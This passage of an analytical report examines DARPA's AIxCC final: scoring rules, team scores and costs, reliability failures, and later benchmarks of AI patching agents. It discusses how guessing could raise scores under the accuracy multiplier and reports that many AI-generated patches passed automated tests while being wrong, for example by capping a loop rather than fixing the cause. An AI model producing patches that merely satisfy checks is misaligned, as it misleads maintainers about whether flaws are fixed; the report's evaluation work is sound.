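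Systems could change or delete bundles until the deadline, and at most one bundle scored for each flaw. A system that immediately found, repaired and bundled a flaw would get 12 points, or 16 if it also handled a matching SARIF broadcast correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has six hours for a task. It submits a PoV after an hour and a half, when the time factor is 0.875, and earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. It submits a patch after three hours, when the factor is 0.75, and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Together these earn 6.25 points. A correct bundle adds half of that, 3.125, for a total of 9.375.

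| What else happens | Points before the multiplier | r | Project score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 9.375 | 1 | 9.375 |
| One bad PoV | 9.375 | 3/4 | 9.34 |
| Nine bad PoVs | 9.375 | 1/4 | 6.41 |
| The patch fixes nothing | 0.875 | 1/3 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the PoV earns 1.75, the patch earns nothing, and the incorrect bundle subtracts 0.875. The patch and the bundle also count as two inaccurate submissions against one accurate one. Without the bundle, the system would have scored 1.64, so most of the lost points come from claiming that the patch worked.

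DARPA intended the multiplier to cancel out any gain from inaccurate submissions. The example suggests that it did so only in part. If the nine bad submissions were failed patches instead of PoVs, and a tenth patch worked at the three-hour mark, the score would again be 6.41, compared with 1.75 for submitting the PoV and giving up.

Guessing at SARIF broadcasts could also raise a team's score. For a team with no other errors, a wrong answer would subtract about 0.04 points, while a right one would add at least 0.5.

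The organisers tested patches against the PoVs only after the deadline, so a system could not keep guessing until the server confirmed a repair. DARPA could also disqualify a team that exploited the scoring formula without addressing vulnerabilities.

### What changed before the scored round

DARPA issued version 1 of the final's guide on 12 March 2025 and version 2 on 6 June. Several of the changes made it cheaper for a system to submit more:

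- In version 1, the accuracy multiplier was 1 − (r − 1)². With nine bad PoVs, the system in the worked example would have scored 4.10 instead of 6.41.
- DARPA had originally counted duplicate PoVs as inaccurate. In version 2, they became neutral, and all of a team's valid PoVs became variants rather than only the one that scored for each flaw. Patches therefore had to pass more tests.
- Under version 1, a patch that fixed only flaws already covered by the system's earlier scoring patches earned nothing and counted as inaccurate. Version 2 introduced the selection process, so a later patch could replace an earlier one, though the replaced patch still counted against accuracy.
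- Version 1 listed wrong bundles as inaccurate but set no limit on how many bundles could score for one flaw. Version 2 allowed one per flaw and one per patch.
- Correct SARIF assessments were missing from version 1's list of accurate submissions, so they earned points without improving r. DARPA added them in version 2.

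## What the final scores measured

Team Atlanta won the final with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues. It shows the points in each category after the accuracy multiplier, and the last column gives the points the multiplier removed.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Final score | Lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
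| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

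Patches brought in 42% of all points, PoVs 29%, bundles 26% and SARIF assessments 3%.

In practice, bundles mostly gave teams points a second time for their patches. The systems usually wrote a patch in response to a particular PoV, so they already had the pairing. Of the 99 bundles that counted, 91 were correct, and seven of the eight wrong ones failed because the patch failed. Bundle points still put Trail of Bits ahead of Theori, which scored higher in every other category and would otherwise have finished about six points ahead.

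SARIF assessments had little effect on the final scores. Trail of Bits judged only one of the 13 reports and still came second. Its system and Team Atlanta's answered only when they had a proof of vulnerability that seemed to match a report, so neither could identify a false one. 42-b3yond-6ug did best, with ten correct answers, two more than a system would have got by calling every report true.

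### How many flaws the systems found and repaired

DARPA also published totals for all the systems together, which count a flaw as found if any system found it.

| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

On stage in August 2025, Carney said that the systems in the final had found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). In an editor's note, DARPA says that the competition's administrator later reviewed the figures and determined that there had been 63 planted flaws, but it does not explain what the other seven were. The numbers found and repaired did not change.

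DARPA's corrected page also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, but it is a share of all the planted flaws. The systems repaired 80% of the flaws they found, up from 68% in the semifinal, so they improved much more at finding flaws than at repairing the ones they had found.

The two events are hard to compare. Systems in the final had more time, far more money and less strict submission rules, but the final's totals combine the work of seven systems, compared with about 40 in the semifinal. No single system came close to the combined total of 54. The best, Team Atlanta's, submitted 43 accurate PoVs, including those for zero-days.

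The published count of zero-days rose from 18 to 25, and the number repaired rose from 11 to 12. DARPA originally reported six zero-days in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and Carney's slides said that more information would follow once the organisers had finished reporting the flaws to maintainers. Zhang and colleagues later listed ten in C and 15 in Java. They do not explain the increase, but the organisers kept updating the data during the study.

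More than half of the 25 flaws were in PDFBox and POI. Many of the Java flaws make a program run out of memory or exhaust its call stack, which can crash it but is less serious than letting an attacker run code. Only one of the 25 was in the three health-care programs. The organisers had planted no flaws in those programs, so it was the only one that any system found there.

### What a success cost

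The teams spent $359,000 on the seven systems' attempts at 53 projects, or about $970 per attempt. DARPA's average cost of about $152 "per competition task" is therefore not the cost of attempting a whole project.

Carney's slides define the $152 differently, as the cost of one successful PoV, patch, SARIF assessment or bundle. At that rate, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes. The accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 accurate submissions, or roughly $830 each. Duplicates probably explain much of the difference, since Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw.

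A maintainer would probably care more about the cost of each repair. Total spending per accurate patch was about $3,300 for Team Atlanta, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $1,600 for Theori. Theori also spent the least per point, the measure that Trail of Bits (2025) used, at $151, compared with $181 for Trail of Bits and $263 for Team Atlanta.

All these figures leave out salaries, the credits that teams used during development, and the time a maintainer would need to review the patches. DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. But bounties are for previously unknown flaws in real products, and the organisers had planted most of the flaws that the systems found.

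### How Theori lost second place

Before the accuracy multiplier, Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. The multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by only 0.6, which left Theori 8.7 points behind and cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

| Team | Accurate PoVs | Accurate patches | Tried patching without a PoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | No |
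| Trail of Bits | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | No |
| Theori | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | Yes |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | Yes |
| Shellphish | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | No |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | Yes |

The three teams whose systems would patch a suspected flaw without first triggering it had the lowest patch accuracy, but this doesn't prove that such patches caused Theori's penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the bad patches from Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain came in bursts on one or two projects, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

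A good argument for patching without a PoV is that some flaws are easy to see in the source code but very hard to trigger, and a maintainer would still want them fixed. Three of the 11 zero-day repairs in Carney's count had no PoV. As a precaution, Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes before submitting a patch without a PoV, and took into account how well its patches with PoVs had done.

The scoring formula also made the gamble attractive. A good patch submitted 45 minutes into a six-hour task earned 5.6 points, so three such patches would have more than offset Theori's entire penalty. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of Theori's 20 accurate patches began without a PoV, so it is unclear whether the strategy raised its score.

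The counterargument is that a system without a crashing input can't confirm that the flaw exists or that the patch fixes it, so someone else has to check. A maintainer who received Theori's 63 patches would have had to read about three for every one that scored, but the multiplier deducted only 7% of the team's points for this. Some of the 43 that didn't score may still have fixed real flaws that nobody had triggered.

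### Skill and uptime

The scored round had seven phases, and the organisers released a group of projects in each. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Team Atlanta scored in all seven. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the teams.

They suspect that a Wireshark project in the third phase filled the disks of both systems. Theori's records show its system still working on first-phase projects during the third phase, which may have made the problem worse. These explanations are hypotheses, because the teams chose which records to send and the organisers' data is incomplete.

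Other teams had different problems:

- A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission code cost it most of its patch points. It had the second-highest PoV score but finished sixth. If it had earned as many patch points for each PoV point as Trail of Bits did, it would have finished second.
- Shellphish reported several faults, including a wrongly configured budget for language models.
- Team Atlanta's system failed silently on all the POI projects, which contained seven planted flaws.

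DARPA had reason to reward reliability, since a tool that runs without supervision is of little use if it keeps crashing. But the contest measured reliability harshly, because each system had one scored run and its team could not intervene, whereas a maintainer could restart a crashed program within minutes. Luck also played a part. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers had no particular reason for the order of the projects. If the Wireshark project did cause the failures, Trail of Bits and Theori might have scored far more with the same software if Wireshark had come last.

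The order also put many easy points late in the round, because the easily triggered flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd came in the third phase or later.

### What basic methods could have achieved

A low score could mean either a weak method or a crash, so Zhang and colleagues tested some basic methods separately on the 63 planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing, with many copies running in parallel, found 34. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats.

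For patching, they gave two simple agents (language models that can search the code and use tools) a working PoV and crash report for each flaw. Anthropic's Claude Code correctly repaired 33 flaws, and MultiRetrieval, which came from Team Atlanta's system, repaired 31. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been available to the finalists. The model fees were $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval.

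The study concludes that a system applying these methods reliably would have placed in the top three. The contest's results make this plausible. Theori came third with 34 accurate PoVs and 20 accurate patches, and Trail of Bits came second with fewer of both.

Running these tools reliably in the final took a great deal of work, however. The fuzzers ran only on harnesses known to reach planted flaws, while the final had about 300. The patching agents received PoVs for every flaw, including those that no finalist triggered, and didn't have to share machines with dozens of other tasks. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper about Team Atlanta's patching system, reports that the system repaired 84 of 92 vulnerabilities in internal tests but 31 of 43 under the final's conditions.

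Together, the finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Fifteen of these were in delta-scans, where a language model could read the code change and work out an input that would reach the flaw. The finalists also repaired 16 flaws that neither simple agent could, but failed to repair nine that at least one of the agents had repaired.

The study has conflicts of interest. Zhang and colleagues include members of three finalist teams (Team Atlanta, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain and Lacrosse) and six people from Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition. ARPA-H and Team Atlanta helped pay for the work. Still, the finding that basic methods could have reached the top three doesn't make the finalists or the organisers look good, which makes it more credible.

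### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The baseline study also found that automatic checks accepted many patches that human reviewers rejected. Among patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

Some of these patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others changed the program's behaviour. One patch made the image library libavif produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and no functional test caught it.

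AIxCC's test against every known PoV would catch more incomplete repairs, but not a picture with the wrong colours.

The contest included some human review. DARPA planned to check immediately that a submission was complete, run automatic tests on it, and carry out analysis and audits after the round. *PatchIsland* reports that the organisers validated patches manually after the competition. But DARPA's stated reasons for counting a patch as inaccurate did not include changes to a program's behaviour that the tests missed, and it is unclear whether a reviewer could have rejected a patch for such a change.

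Zhang and colleagues report that 16% to 21% of patches from the more accurate finalists were semantically incorrect, meaning that they passed the tests but were wrong. These percentages match the shares of Team Atlanta's and Trail of Bits' patches that the contest counted as inaccurate, but patches could also be inaccurate for other reasons, such as failing to build. The percentages therefore do not measure how many of the scoring patches a maintainer would have rejected.

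*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents, including those of AIxCC's top three teams, on 213 tasks in C and C++. The best three agents stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time. The rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried further crashing inputs, and to about half when they also ran the projects' own tests and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version. AIxCC also used extra crashing inputs and functional tests, but it did not compare outputs. The *PatchBench* tasks were harder than usual because the researchers chose flaws whose correct repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report.

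### Newer systems on the same flaws

The winning system has found real flaws since the contest, but only after more engineering. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that all seven published systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on the competition's cloud set-up. They adapted Team Atlanta's winning system to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

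General-purpose coding agents have also improved quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on the final's 63 planted flaws, again supplying a PoV for each. The best combination correctly repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36. Claude Code had repaired 33 in the 2025 baseline study, but that figure combined three runs while each 2026 agent had only one, so the real improvement may be larger. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. In the Log4j task, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols when the correct repair was to disable it.

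OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* reports how well agents could find and repair 51 of the final's flaws. Each agent had three attempts per flaw, with up to $30 of model use per attempt, and a flaw counted if any attempt succeeded.

| Agent and model | Found | Found and repaired | Average model cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 47 (92%) | 42 (82%) | $9.52 |
| Opencode, GLM-5.1 | 43 (84%) | 35 (69%) | $1.73 |
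| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31 (61%) | 29 (57%) | $1.55 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 (59%) | 28 (55%) | $1.15 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 (45%) | 16 (31%) | $0.91 |

By these percentages, one general-purpose agent did better in 2026 than all seven finalists together in 2025, when they found 86% of the flaws and repaired 68%. Several differences between the tests favour the newer agent. OpenSSF left out 12 of the 63 flaws, gave the agent repeated attempts, and did not require it to keep running through a week of overlapping tasks. OpenSSF also checked repairs automatically, so some of the 42 repairs may be wrong in ways that only a human reviewer would notice. Newer models may also have seen some of the flaws in training, because DARPA planned to publish the final's tasks from October 2025.

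OpenSSF's full collection has 304 flaws, including many from outside the final. Fuzzing alone found 80 of them. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 244, including all but six of those 80.
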